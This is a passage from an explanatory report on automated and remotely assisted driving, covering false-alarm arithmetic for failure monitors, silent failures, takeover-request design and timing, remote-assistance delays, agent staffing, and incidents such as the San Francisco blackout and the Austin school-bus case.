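About 99 in every 100 alarms are false, even though the monitor is 99% accurate. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be correct.

The same arithmetic applies to conformal thresholds. *SAFE* describes a flagged attempt as a failure declared with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which a reader could easily mistake for the probability that the robot is failing. If α is 5%, the robot fails in 1% of attempts, and the detector catches 90% of those failures, then only about 15% of flagged attempts are real failures.

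Drivers would consider many of these nuisance alarms, or unnecessary alerts, and after enough of them may start to ignore real ones. Waiting to see whether a hazard persists, as Uber's car did in Tempe, removes some false alarms but uses up time the driver may need.

A false-alarm percentage means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. A monitor that runs 20 times a second with a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce 12 false alarms a minute if the checks were independent. In practice, consecutive images are so similar that false alarms come in bursts. Wang and Zhou tested an alarm designed to predict when driver assistance would switch off. At one setting, it gave false alarms in 5.3% of short intervals but in 10.0% of the longer windows that contained them.

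*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports false-alarm rates for a monitor that checks whether other road users are likely to do what the car expects. In ordinary city driving, the monitor raised two false alarms in just under six minutes, or about 0.3 a minute. An earlier version, which had to make a judgement even when it lacked grounds for one, raised nine on the same footage. On motorway footage, outside the conditions it was designed for, the newer version raised 7.5 a minute. The samples are tiny, and the monitor ran more often on the motorway footage, so only the large difference between the city and motorway rates is informative.

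A second check can remove many false alarms. If GPT-4 performed as well on the alarms in the base-rate example as it did in the air-taxi test, it would keep 88 of the 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 of the 9,999 false ones. The share of correct alarms would rise from 1% to 8%, but the system would miss 12 dangerous situations in 100 instead of one. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. A statistical check flags anomalies, and a model that interprets images then discards those that don't threaten the task.

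### How much warning monitors give on real roads

Results are much weaker in real driving than in simulation. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark built from recordings of ordinary drivers using driver assistance, tests how well models predict whether a driver will take over. The table compares its best result with those of Wang and Zhou and of the fast check in simulated driving.

| Monitor | Events detected | False alarms | Typical warning |
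|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, simulated driving, perfect object list | 95% | 5% of normal scenes | Not applicable (separate scenes) |
| Wang and Zhou, real driving | 33% | 2.3% of windows | 1.0 s |
| *BATON*, real driving | 28% | 1 per hour | 3.0 s |

The rows measure different things, so they can't be ranked. Drivers also take over for many harmless reasons, which a model may be unable to predict. Still, a warning one second ahead is too late for a person who needs an average of 2.7 seconds to respond. The 3.0 seconds in the last row was the longest warning the test allowed, so the model may sometimes have been able to warn earlier.

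The warning times also leave out missed events. In Wang and Zhou's test, the alarm came at least one second ahead for only 20% of all events. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) counts a missed event as zero seconds of warning. By that measure, the median warning in both real-driving tests would be zero, because the monitors missed more than half of the events.

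The driving model in openpilot, which is already used on the road, estimates the probability that it will disengage. *BATON* compared it with a simple statistical model on only five test drives. On a measure that combines detection with the share of correct alarms, where 1 is perfect, openpilot's model scored 0.10 per event and the statistical model scored 0.73.

### Failures that raise no alarm

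A program crash or a disconnected sensor is usually visible. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) contrasts such faults with silent failures, in which the machine makes an error without detecting it. For example, it might treat an unusable path as usable and keep driving normally.

Any design that relies on a takeover request will fail to handle a silent failure, because the machine never issues the request. A longer time budget or a louder chime doesn't help, since both start with the request. The chance that a handover prevents a crash is therefore at most the chance that the monitor detects the problem in time. If the monitor detects 80% of problems, even a perfect fallback user who depends on its requests will get no warning of the other 20%.

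Level 2 drivers are supposed to notice failures that come without warning, but they often do this poorly. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) reviews experiments in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly when lane-keeping failed silently, and left their lane more often. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than people who had been driving manually. Displays that show the car's planned path have helped drivers in some studies, probably because they make an error visible before the car acts on it.

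The newest evidence on silent failures concerns end-to-end driving models, in which one large network turns camera images into a planned path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) examined collisions involving two such models in simulated emergencies. In about 96% of the collisions, the model had detected the vehicle it hit but did not plan a path that avoided it. A monitor that checked only whether the car had detected nearby objects would probably not have raised an alarm in those cases.

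In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several monitors on VAD, another end-to-end model. They first looked for cases in which the planned path was on average more than 2 m from a human driver's, or led to a collision that the human avoided. Monitors that scored images by how unfamiliar they were did little or no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53. Monitors trained on examples of such failures did much better. The best used only the car's motion, its navigation command and the planned path, and reached 0.90. Adding the model's internal signals did not improve it.

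The trained monitors were much worse at predicting when the planned path would pass within a metre of another road user, with an AUROC of about 0.70. If the scores for dangerous and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with that AUROC detects only about 6% of the dangerous cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Under the same assumption, even an AUROC of 0.92, the best that Advani and colleagues found for distance from the human path alone, means detecting only 37% at that false-alarm rate.

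Distance from the human path may also be the wrong thing to predict. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that one model's plans were typically 1.2 m from the human path in simulated drives that ended in a collision, and 2.0 m from it in drives that were completed. A driver who swerves around an obstacle is far from the usual path for a good reason. Advani's tests share this limitation, because they scored recorded scenes, in which the car never carried out its plan.

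Retraining the planner can prevent some silent failures that a monitor would miss. Seyam and colleagues generated 50 dangerous scenes aimed at the weaknesses of each planner, paired each scene with a safe escape, and trained the planner on them. Collision rates in the simulated emergencies fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for one planner and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the other. These situations were staged to be dangerous, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the planners would crash on an ordinary road.

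## What should a request for help say, and how should control pass?

When a car detects a problem it can't handle, it has to get the driver's attention and hand over control without making the situation worse. If only a few seconds remain, a simple signal that reaches the driver through more than one sense works best. With half a minute or more, the car can prepare the driver in stages and explain what is coming.

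### Light, sound and vibration

Sound and vibration, unlike a dashboard light, reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, and vibration also reaches someone wearing headphones. In Zhang and colleagues' regression model, adding vibration to an audible request cuts the reference driver's takeover time from 2.15 to 1.80 seconds, while adding a light makes no significant difference. The studies behind the model rarely combined sound with vibration, so the 1.80-second figure depends on the assumption that their effects multiply.

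Designers can also vary how urgent a sound seems. Sun and colleagues used a single tone of 200–300 Hz at 50–70 decibels for their basic request. Their urgent version sounded twice and was higher (400–500 Hz) and louder (80–90 decibels). Drivers may switch off alarms they find annoying, so if a car uses the urgent version for every motorway exit, the driver could have switched it off before an emergency.

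Some drivers can't hear either version. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested requests that used only light and vibration. Forty people drove a simulator at about 97 km/h until roadworks blocked the middle lane. They had to brake, choose a side and avoid the cars following in the neighbouring lanes. None had reported hearing loss, so the researchers simulated it for half of them with earplugs and headphones playing white noise. Each person took control 18 times.

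| Signal | Time to first brake or steering input | Time to steer by 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Light and vibration | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

Participants took over almost 0.4 seconds sooner with the combined signal than with light alone, which equals about 10 m of travel at this speed. Vibration alone had no such advantage, and some participants found it hard to feel through the seat.

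Simulated hearing loss made no significant difference, but with 20 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Earplugs also can't reproduce the habits of people who have lived with hearing loss for years and may scan the road more. Because nobody in the experiment received an audible request, the results don't show whether light and vibration work as well as sound for drivers who can hear. Chu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that compared all seven combinations of light, vibration and sound. Drivers in that experiment responded fastest to all three together.

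### What context helps, and what it costs

A request can explain why help is needed, show where the hazard is or suggest an action. Chu and colleagues compared three pictures, each with its own vibration pattern. A red circle meant only that the driver should take over, a green arrow pointed to the safer lane, and a drawing of two cars showed which side another vehicle was approaching from.

Drivers reacted to the circle in 1.45 seconds on average, to the drawing in 1.58 and to the arrow in 1.61. The drawing and arrow, which carry more meaning, therefore slowed reactions by about 0.15 seconds, but the average time until drivers started to steer around the roadworks did not differ significantly. The drawing seems to have made the manoeuvre smoother. With light and vibration together, peak acceleration (braking and sideways movement combined) averaged 9.1 m/s² after the circle, 8.1 after the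 arrow and 7.6 after the drawing. Even 7.6 m/s² is close to the deceleration of an emergency stop.

How a request is signalled matters as much as what it says. When only vibration conveyed the suggested direction, drivers took 2.94 seconds to start steering, the slowest result in the experiment. They probably had to work out what an unfamiliar pattern on their back meant, whereas the pictures resembled ordinary dashboard symbols.

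Earlier evidence on whether to describe the hazard or suggest an action is mixed. Chu and colleagues cite one experiment with 24 people, who responded slightly faster to suggested actions, and another with 21, who responded slightly faster to descriptions. Both differences were only marginally significant. Zhang and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that showing the direction of the hazard had almost no effect on takeover time, but they did not measure whether it improved the driving that followed.

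Suggesting an action can also mislead the driver. A car often requests help because it can't interpret the scene, which makes any lane it recommends unreliable. An arrow could send the driver into a motorcyclist the sensors missed. Every request in the experiment by Chu and colleagues was valid, so drivers never had to reject bad advice. Advice is much safer at a motorway exit, because the map shows which way the driver needs to go.

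Explanations take the longest. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes an experiment by Walch and colleagues in which drivers grasped the wheel significantly later when the request came with an explanation. The drivers didn't need to understand the situation to respond, so the explanation was unlikely to help them.

At 150 words a minute, a 15-word spoken explanation lasts 6 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 217 m. If the car must use speech, it should put "take over" first, so that the driver can act before the sentence ends. Even those two words take 0.8 seconds, which is sometimes too long. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-car tests in which two cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before they left their lane.

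### Prepare, then act

A two-stage request separates getting ready from taking over. At the first signal, the driver looks up and reaches for the wheel while the car keeps driving. The driver takes control at the second signal.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, looked for the best interval between the two warnings. Thirty-two people aged 19 to 26 played Tetris on a phone while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h. A voice said "attention please", then 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds later it said "take over please". The second message always came 7 seconds before an obstacle. Participants rated their own situation awareness after each drive.

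| Interval between messages | First hand on the wheel | Takeover time after the second message | Situation awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.3 s after the second message | 1.52 s | 23.7 |
| 5 s | 1.4 s before it | 1.15 s | 26.5 |
| 7 s | 2.6 s before it | 1.25 s | 25.5 |
| 9 s | 3.6 s before it | 1.52 s | 25.9 |

The researchers recommend 5 seconds, although takeover times after 5 and 7 seconds did not differ significantly and drivers rated both intervals as about right. They attribute the slower takeovers at 3 seconds to poor awareness, and suspect that at 9 seconds drivers' attention had drifted away again. Judging by the hand times, a simpler reason for the 3-second result may be that the average driver was still reaching for the wheel when the second message came.

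The evidence for exactly 5 seconds is weak. A longer interval also meant an earlier first message, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the interval from that of the total notice, which ranged from 10 to 16 seconds. The road was empty, everyone avoided the obstacle, and the interval made no difference to peak acceleration.

The general idea of an early signal has better support. The researchers cite two earlier experiments in which two-stage requests led to better takeovers than a single request. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests* also describes an experiment by van der Heiden and colleagues in which an alert 20 seconds before the request led to faster braking and a lower heart rate. Hasegawa, Wu and Kihara (2024) found in *Two-stage transition procedure reduces potential hazards on planned transitions in automated driving* that drivers changed lanes better after a two-stage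 handover.

A sudden hazard doesn't leave time for both stages. Five seconds to prepare and seven to act make 12 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 433 m. The car in the earlier braking example first detected the obstacle at 250 m. Liang and colleagues describe the preparation stage as a comfort buffer, because the time after the second signal must still cover both the takeover and the manoeuvre. If there isn't enough time for both stages, the car has to skip the preparation stage.

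### What driver monitoring can detect

A car can choose its signals better if it can detect what the driver is doing. A camera behind the wheel or near the mirror, usually with infrared light so it also works at night, tracks the driver's pupils, eyelids and head. Software estimates where the driver is looking and how long the eyes stay closed, since long closures suggest drowsiness. The camera or seat sensors can detect that the driver is leaning back or has turned towards a passenger, and the steering wheel can detect a touch or a turning force.

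The car can infer from these measurements whether the driver is awake, could see a light and could reach the controls quickly. It can then adapt the request, for example by adding vibration for someone looking at a phone, and can make the request earlier. In a handful of studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer on average to take over than alert drivers with no other task.

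But the car still can't detect whether the driver understands the road ahead, which was the problem in the test-track crashes described earlier. Steering and pedal inputs are a better measure of how well someone is driving, but they mostly come after the takeover, when it is too late to change the request.

Azimi and colleagues found in their July 2026 experiment, described earlier, that even measurements of the body are hard to interpret. With no extra task, the 38 drivers took an average of 15.1 seconds from the first input to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the crash scene. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed the average for the pedestrian by more than half a second. The paper labels the pedestrian the first event and the crash scene the second. If drivers met them in that order, practice could explain part of the difference between the two times.

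Surprisingly, drivers showed the most arousal when they had nothing else to do. Before the pedestrian appeared, they averaged about five brief rises in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, compared with three during the conversation and two during the memory task. They also rated the memory-task condition as less mentally demanding than having no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for something to go wrong is itself demanding, or that drivers neglected the memory task to watch the road. A monitor that treated high arousal as overload would therefore most often flag drivers who were simply watching, and one that treated idle drivers as rested could be just as wrong.

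The researchers recommend earlier or more urgent requests when the hazard is a pedestrian than when it is a stationary crash scene. Requests are easy to make more urgent but often hard to make earlier, because the car has nothing to detect before a pedestrian suddenly steps out.

### Switching, blending and refusing

In the simplest kind of transfer, a single action by the driver switches the automation off. Sun and colleagues used this method, so one press of the brake pedal gave the driver control of both speed and steering. This method is easy to understand, but there may be a moment when nobody is steering.

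In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, participants had to brake first to switch the automation off. With light and vibration together, they turned the wheel past 2 degrees about 0.75 seconds after their first input, and the car travelled 20 m in that time. This hardly matters on a straight road, but on a bend with a 500 m radius, a car that carried straight on for 20 m would end up 0.4 m outside its path.

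Transferring one control at a time avoids this gap but can create a worse one, as it did in the Autopilot crashes described earlier, when the car held its speed with nobody steering.

In a gradual transfer, the car blends the driver's steering with its own:

steering angle = α × driver's angle + (1 − α) × machine's angle

Here α is the driver's share of control, which rises from 0 to 1 over a second or more. Suppose a startled driver jerks the wheel 20 degrees to the left when α is 0.25, while the machine is steering straight. The blended angle is only 5 degrees, so the car doesn't swerve. Another design leaves the driver's wheel fully connected and uses a motor to push it gently towards the machine's path. The driver can feel this force and overcome it.

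Blending the driver's steering with the machine's works well when both follow roughly the same path, but it can be dangerous when they differ. If the driver steers 10 degrees left around an obstacle and the machine steers 10 degrees right, an equal blend goes straight into it, even though either choice alone might have been safe. Blending also weakens a swerve that the driver needs to make. These problems make it better suited to a planned exit than to an emergency.

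The car also needs a rule for what counts as taking over. *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* describes a proposed Level 3 scheme that registers a takeover when the driver turns the wheel with a torque above 2 newton metres or presses the brake pedal past 5% of its travel. Suppose a fallback user bends down for a dropped phone and knocks the wheel with a knee. If the wheel has a radius of 19 cm, a force of about 10.5 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a litre of water, is enough to reach the torque threshold. If the car made no other check, the knock would give the user control while they were looking at the floor.

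To prevent this, the car could refuse the transfer unless it also detects hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, or unless the force lasts half a second. At 130 km/h, the car travels 18 m in that time. A more serious risk of refusing is that the driver may be swerving around something the car has failed to detect, in which case the human input is the only safeguard left. The car has a much better reason to refuse a brief push from someone who is looking away than to refuse an input because it conflicts with the car's planned path.

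If the car's automated driving system has switched off by mistake, it could take control back and announce this clearly. Without a clear announcement, the driver may look up, start steering and find the wheel resisting.

A machine can also decline to give up control because too little time is left. The proposed scheme calculates the available time as

(distance to the hazard − minimum safe distance)/speed

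and compares it with the time the driver needs to react, take the controls and steady the car. At 130 km/h, with a hazard 250 m ahead and a minimum safe distance of 50 m, 5.5 seconds are available. That is less than the eight to ten seconds that drivers needed to settle in the experiments by Gruden and colleagues. The scheme would then warn the driver more urgently and start to brake or steer clear by itself.

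### A planned motorway exit, second by second

A planned motorway exit leaves more time for a handover than an emergency does, but drivers given up to 60 seconds' notice may misjudge how urgent the situation is, according to *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* (2023). In that simulator study, 32 people left a motorway under different request designs. Requests in several stages made them less likely to switch back and forth between the road and their other activity, and they spent less time preparing.

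*When there is no rush to take over* (2026) tested a takeover request in three stages (information, warning and command) with 32 drivers. Drivers looked at the road and took over sooner with the staged request than with a single one, and their mental workload was lower. The benefits were greatest for women and for drivers who waited until the command to respond.

Working backwards from the exit helps in choosing the times. The slowest takeover in Eriksson and Stanton's study of unhurried takeovers, summarised by Claims Journal (2017), lasted 25.7 seconds. Adding 10 seconds for the driver to settle gives 35.7, so the command should come about 36 seconds before the exit. Leaving 7 seconds between the warning and the command puts the warning at 43 seconds. This timing fits a finding by Tan and Zhang, cited by Gruden and colleagues, that drivers' awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' notice,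 because even a slow starter gets that much.

The table applies these times to a car in the right-hand lane at 100 km/h. The driver's times at the warning and command stages come from the Tetris experiment, so real drivers with no obstacle ahead may well be slower. The 2-second blend is illustrative.

| Time to exit | Distance | Car | Typical driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1,670 m | Plays a soft chime, shows "Exit in one minute" and starts a countdown | Finishes a message |
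| 43 s | 1,190 m | Pauses any film on its own screen, vibrates the seat and says "Get ready to drive" | Looks up and puts the phone away |
| 39 s | 1,080 m | Detects eyes on the road and a hand on the wheel | Checks the mirrors |
| 36 s | 1,000 m | Uses light, sound and vibration, and says "Take over, exit right" | Gets ready to steer |
| 35 s | 970 m | Starts a 2-second blend | Starts to steer |
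| 33 s | 920 m | Confirms that the driver has full control | Drives |
| 23 s | 640 m | Keeps emergency braking available | Has settled into steady driving |
| 0 s | 0 m | Keeps emergency braking available | Steers into the exit lane |

The countdown is based on *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions*, in which Pfleging studied countdowns and shrinking bars as warnings before a planned handover. If the driver doesn't respond to the command, the car can repeat it more insistently. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers in a simulated car were sometimes allowed to sleep. The car first raised the reclined seat, then sounded a tone every 5 seconds, and continuously for the last 5 seconds of its 30-second request.

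In the exit example, the car should stop offering the driver control for this exit 10 seconds before reaching it, with 280 m left. Someone who takes the wheel later would have to leave the motorway before their driving had settled, and might swerve to make the exit. If the road beyond the exit is still within the system's ODD, the car can stay in its lane, announce "Exit missed, finding a new route" and prepare the driver again for the next exit.

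## When can a remote person help?

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so it asks a person at a desk for help, who may be in another country. That person can help when the vehicle has already stopped or can drive on safely until the answer arrives. They can rarely prevent a collision, because an answer usually takes seconds. Even a prompt answer can be wrong. In January 2026, a wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus that was picking up children.

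### Advising the vehicle and driving it

Remote staff can either advise a vehicle that is still driving itself (remote assistance) or drive it themselves (remote driving). In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox answered that their staff only assist. Tesla also lets its staff drive, as a last resort.

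*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the people who support Aurora's driverless lorries to dispatchers. They can explain an unusual road closure, for example, but the lorry acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. In an example from Motional's letter, a robotaxi stops at a blocked pick-up area and sends a proposed plan to a remote agent, who approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row. Some of Waymo's requests are much simpler, such as a check on whether the car is clean.

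Remote advice can still determine what a vehicle does. May Mobility's agents never operate the controls, but they can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. Without that approval, the vehicle would presumably stay where it is.

Tesla's remote staff can tell a car to move a short distance forwards or backwards, change its route or restart its systems. If nothing else works, they can drive it themselves. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this is meant to let staff move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

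Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told Senator Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### How far the vehicle travels before help arrives

Before a remote person can respond, a camera has to capture the scene, a computer has to compress the video, and the network has to carry it to a screen. The response then has to travel back. The table adds up these delays for a remote driver who brakes for a hazard and for an agent who answers a question.

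| Stage | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the next image | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Computers compress and unpack the video | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| Network carries it to the person | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Screen shows the image | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Person responds | 0.87 s | 5.00 s |
| Network carries the response back | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| **Total** | **1.27 s** | **5.40 s** |
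| Distance at 10 km/h | 3.5 m | 15 m |
| Distance at 50 km/h | 18 m | 75 m |

Only some of these values are measurements. The network delay is the median that Waymo gave for its American centres. The 0.87 seconds is how long drivers took to brake for a conspicuous stop sign in one of the takeover experiments described earlier, so it suits a remote driver who is already watching closely. The camera and screen values are the longest waits at 30 images a second and 60 screen updates a second. The compression time is an assumption, and Waymo's network figure may already include some of it. The 5 seconds for an agent is also an assumption, because Waymo says only that the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

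The 75 m for assistance is probably less dangerous than the 18 m for remote driving, because the ADS is still driving during an exchange with an agent and can brake for a pedestrian. A remotely driven car may depend on the person, who in this example sees the scene 0.25 seconds late. At 50 km/h, the car travels 3.5 m in that time. The person also sees the effect of a steering correction only after 0.4 seconds, and may have made another correction by then.

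Tesla's speed limit greatly shortens the stopping distance. At 16 km/h, the car travels 5.7 m in 1.27 seconds and needs another 2.5 m to stop at a deceleration of 4 m/s², a total of about 8 m. At 50 km/h, the total would be 42 m. Even at 16 km/h, a remote operator still couldn't stop in time if a child ran out 5 m ahead. Tesla told Markey that it limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection before it accepts commands, but did not say whether the car would still brake for a pedestrian by itself.

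The companies' network delays differ widely. The table combines their letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| Company | One-way network delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (Philippines), medians | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
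| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Up to 16 km/h |

Motional's two figures probably differ because video takes longer to send than a short instruction. Waymo gave medians, which half of all messages exceed, but not the worst case, which Markey had also asked for. The most important gap is Tesla's, because delay matters most in remote driving and Tesla is the only company whose staff can drive its cars remotely. Markey's office cites research that found remote driving could become dangerous at a delay of 300 ms, but knows of no such threshold for remote assistance.

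Markey's staff also criticise Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, partly because the connection is slower. Waymo replies that physical distance matters less than the route through the network, and that its American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The Philippine centres are 0.1 seconds slower each way. If someone there were driving a car remotely at 50 km/h, it would travel another 2.8 m before responding. The delay makes little difference when an agent takes 5 seconds to answer a question.

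When events move too fast for advice, a remote person can still help afterwards. In Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit a student in the road, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. At 17 mph the car would have travelled 41 m during a 5.4-second exchange with an agent, so an agent could have helped prevent the collision only if the car had asked long before it reached the student. Waymo says its requests for help aren't designed for avoiding collisions.

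### How many agents does a fleet need?

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Whether that is enough depends on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes to handle. All seven companies Markey asked refused to say how often their vehicles request help.

The average number of busy agents is

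vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60.

Suppose each of the 3,000 vehicles requests help once an hour, and each request takes an agent one minute. Then 3,000 × 1 × 1 ÷ 60 = 50 agents are busy on average, and 70 are enough. The extra 20 are needed because requests don't arrive evenly. If vehicles send requests independently and handling times vary randomly around a minute, the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives a 0.5% chance that a vehicle has to wait when there are 70 agents.

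That margin disappears quickly as the request rate rises. At 1.3 requests an hour, an average of 65 of the 70 agents are busy, and more than two in five requests have to wait, though only for about 12 seconds. At 1.4, all 70 agents would have to work without a pause.

If each vehicle makes three requests an hour, the fleet sends 150 requests a minute and needs 150 agents. With 70 agents answering 70 requests a minute, the queue grows by 80 vehicles a minute at first. It would then level off, because a waiting vehicle doesn't ask again. If each vehicle drives for 20 minutes between requests, about 1,530 of the 3,000 would be waiting at any time, for around 22 minutes each.

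These request rates and handling times are invented. Waymo says most interactions last only seconds. If each takes 10 seconds, 70 agents could handle more than eight requests per vehicle per hour, so we can't tell from the number of agents whether Waymo's cars request help rarely or often.

Seventy agents working on one vehicle each can attend to at most 2.3% of 3,000 vehicles at once, so people can't be secretly driving the fleet. Markey's staff make the more modest argument that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The public can't test that argument without knowing how often vehicles request help.

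Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because a car may send a request even when it can confidently proceed. It also says that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. This is a reasonable objection to judging driving skill by requests, but a less convincing reason to keep the number secret. A request can take up an agent's time even if the car no longer needs the answer, and the number would show how close the agents are to being overwhelmed.

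The available figures don't show how often vehicles need remote help. A footnote to one of Senator Edward J. Markey's letters mentions an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened about 30 times a day. That account dates from 2021 and gives a rate per operator, not per vehicle. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, requests about obstacles would have fallen by 99%. But the share would also fall if other requests had become more common, so it doesn't show how much help Motional's cars need today.

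### The San Francisco blackout

The staffing calculation assumes that vehicles request help independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

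Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals, but it also acknowledges a problem with the cars' requests for help. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, quotes the company's account as saying that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the requests came in a spike, which created a backlog and delayed some answers.

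When one traffic signal fails, asking a remote agent to confirm a car's decision causes little delay, but during a blackout every car in the area may ask at once. If 700 cars each needed one minute of help at the same moment, 70 free agents would take 10 minutes to answer them all. If ordinary requests from other cities kept 50 of those agents busy, the remaining 20 would take 35 minutes. Cars that get an answer may then drive to the next dark signal and ask again, while those still waiting hold up the traffic behind them.

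The numbers in this example are again invented. We can't tell from the 7,000 successful crossings how many cars stalled, but they suggest that the cars could often handle dark signals without help. If a car requested help when it could have crossed on its own, the request itself may have caused the delay.

Waymo's main change was to give the whole fleet information about regional power outages so that cars can cross dark junctions more decisively, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports. This makes more sense than hiring enough agents for the worst day. Answering 700 simultaneous requests within a minute would take 700 agents, nearly all of whom would be idle on an ordinary Saturday. The requests concerned many junctions, but knowing that the power was out across the district would have helped with all of them.

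With fewer requests, people also have fewer chances to catch mistakes. A car that is wrong about whose turn it is would previously have waited for an agent, but may now drive on. Whether the change makes junctions safer depends on how often agents used to correct the cars, and Waymo has not published that figure either.

During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then sent them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its training for the police and fire services. Zoox tracks how busy its agents are so that it can reduce the load earlier, by calling in more agents, moving requests to another centre or offering fewer robotaxis to passengers. Taking fewer bookings can prevent a gradual overload, but it doesn't help cars that are already in traffic when an outage begins.

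The order in which agents answer also matters. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff may have had to move particular cars first. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, and the request from the front car in a line of ten arrives eighth, the first seven answers may go to cars that can't move. Agents would clear the line sooner by starting with the front car, but they need a map of all the cars to identify it. What a car should do while it waits is a separate problem, since stopping in the middle of a junction isn't safe.

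### The Austin school bus

There was enough time for a person to respond in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

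A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, so remote agents are not the only ones who make this mistake.

Markey's staff ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated images. Neither problem seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, not in the Philippines, where Waymo requires only a local licence. The car was stationary, and the stop arms were still out when it drove on, so even an image several seconds old could have shown them.

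The Austin case weakens all seven companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can do this when it can check the advice against its own sensors. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter it. But advice is hardest to check when a vehicle most needs it. The car in Austin had asked for help because it was unsure about the bus's signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

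The agent's mistake was also different from the fault that had led Waymo to recall its cars a month earlier. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces that fault to a software release of August 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly register that they were blocking it and drive on to clear the way. An update, which Waymo finished installing across the fleet on 17 November, stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing the way, but it could not correct an agent who told a car that there was no active school bus.

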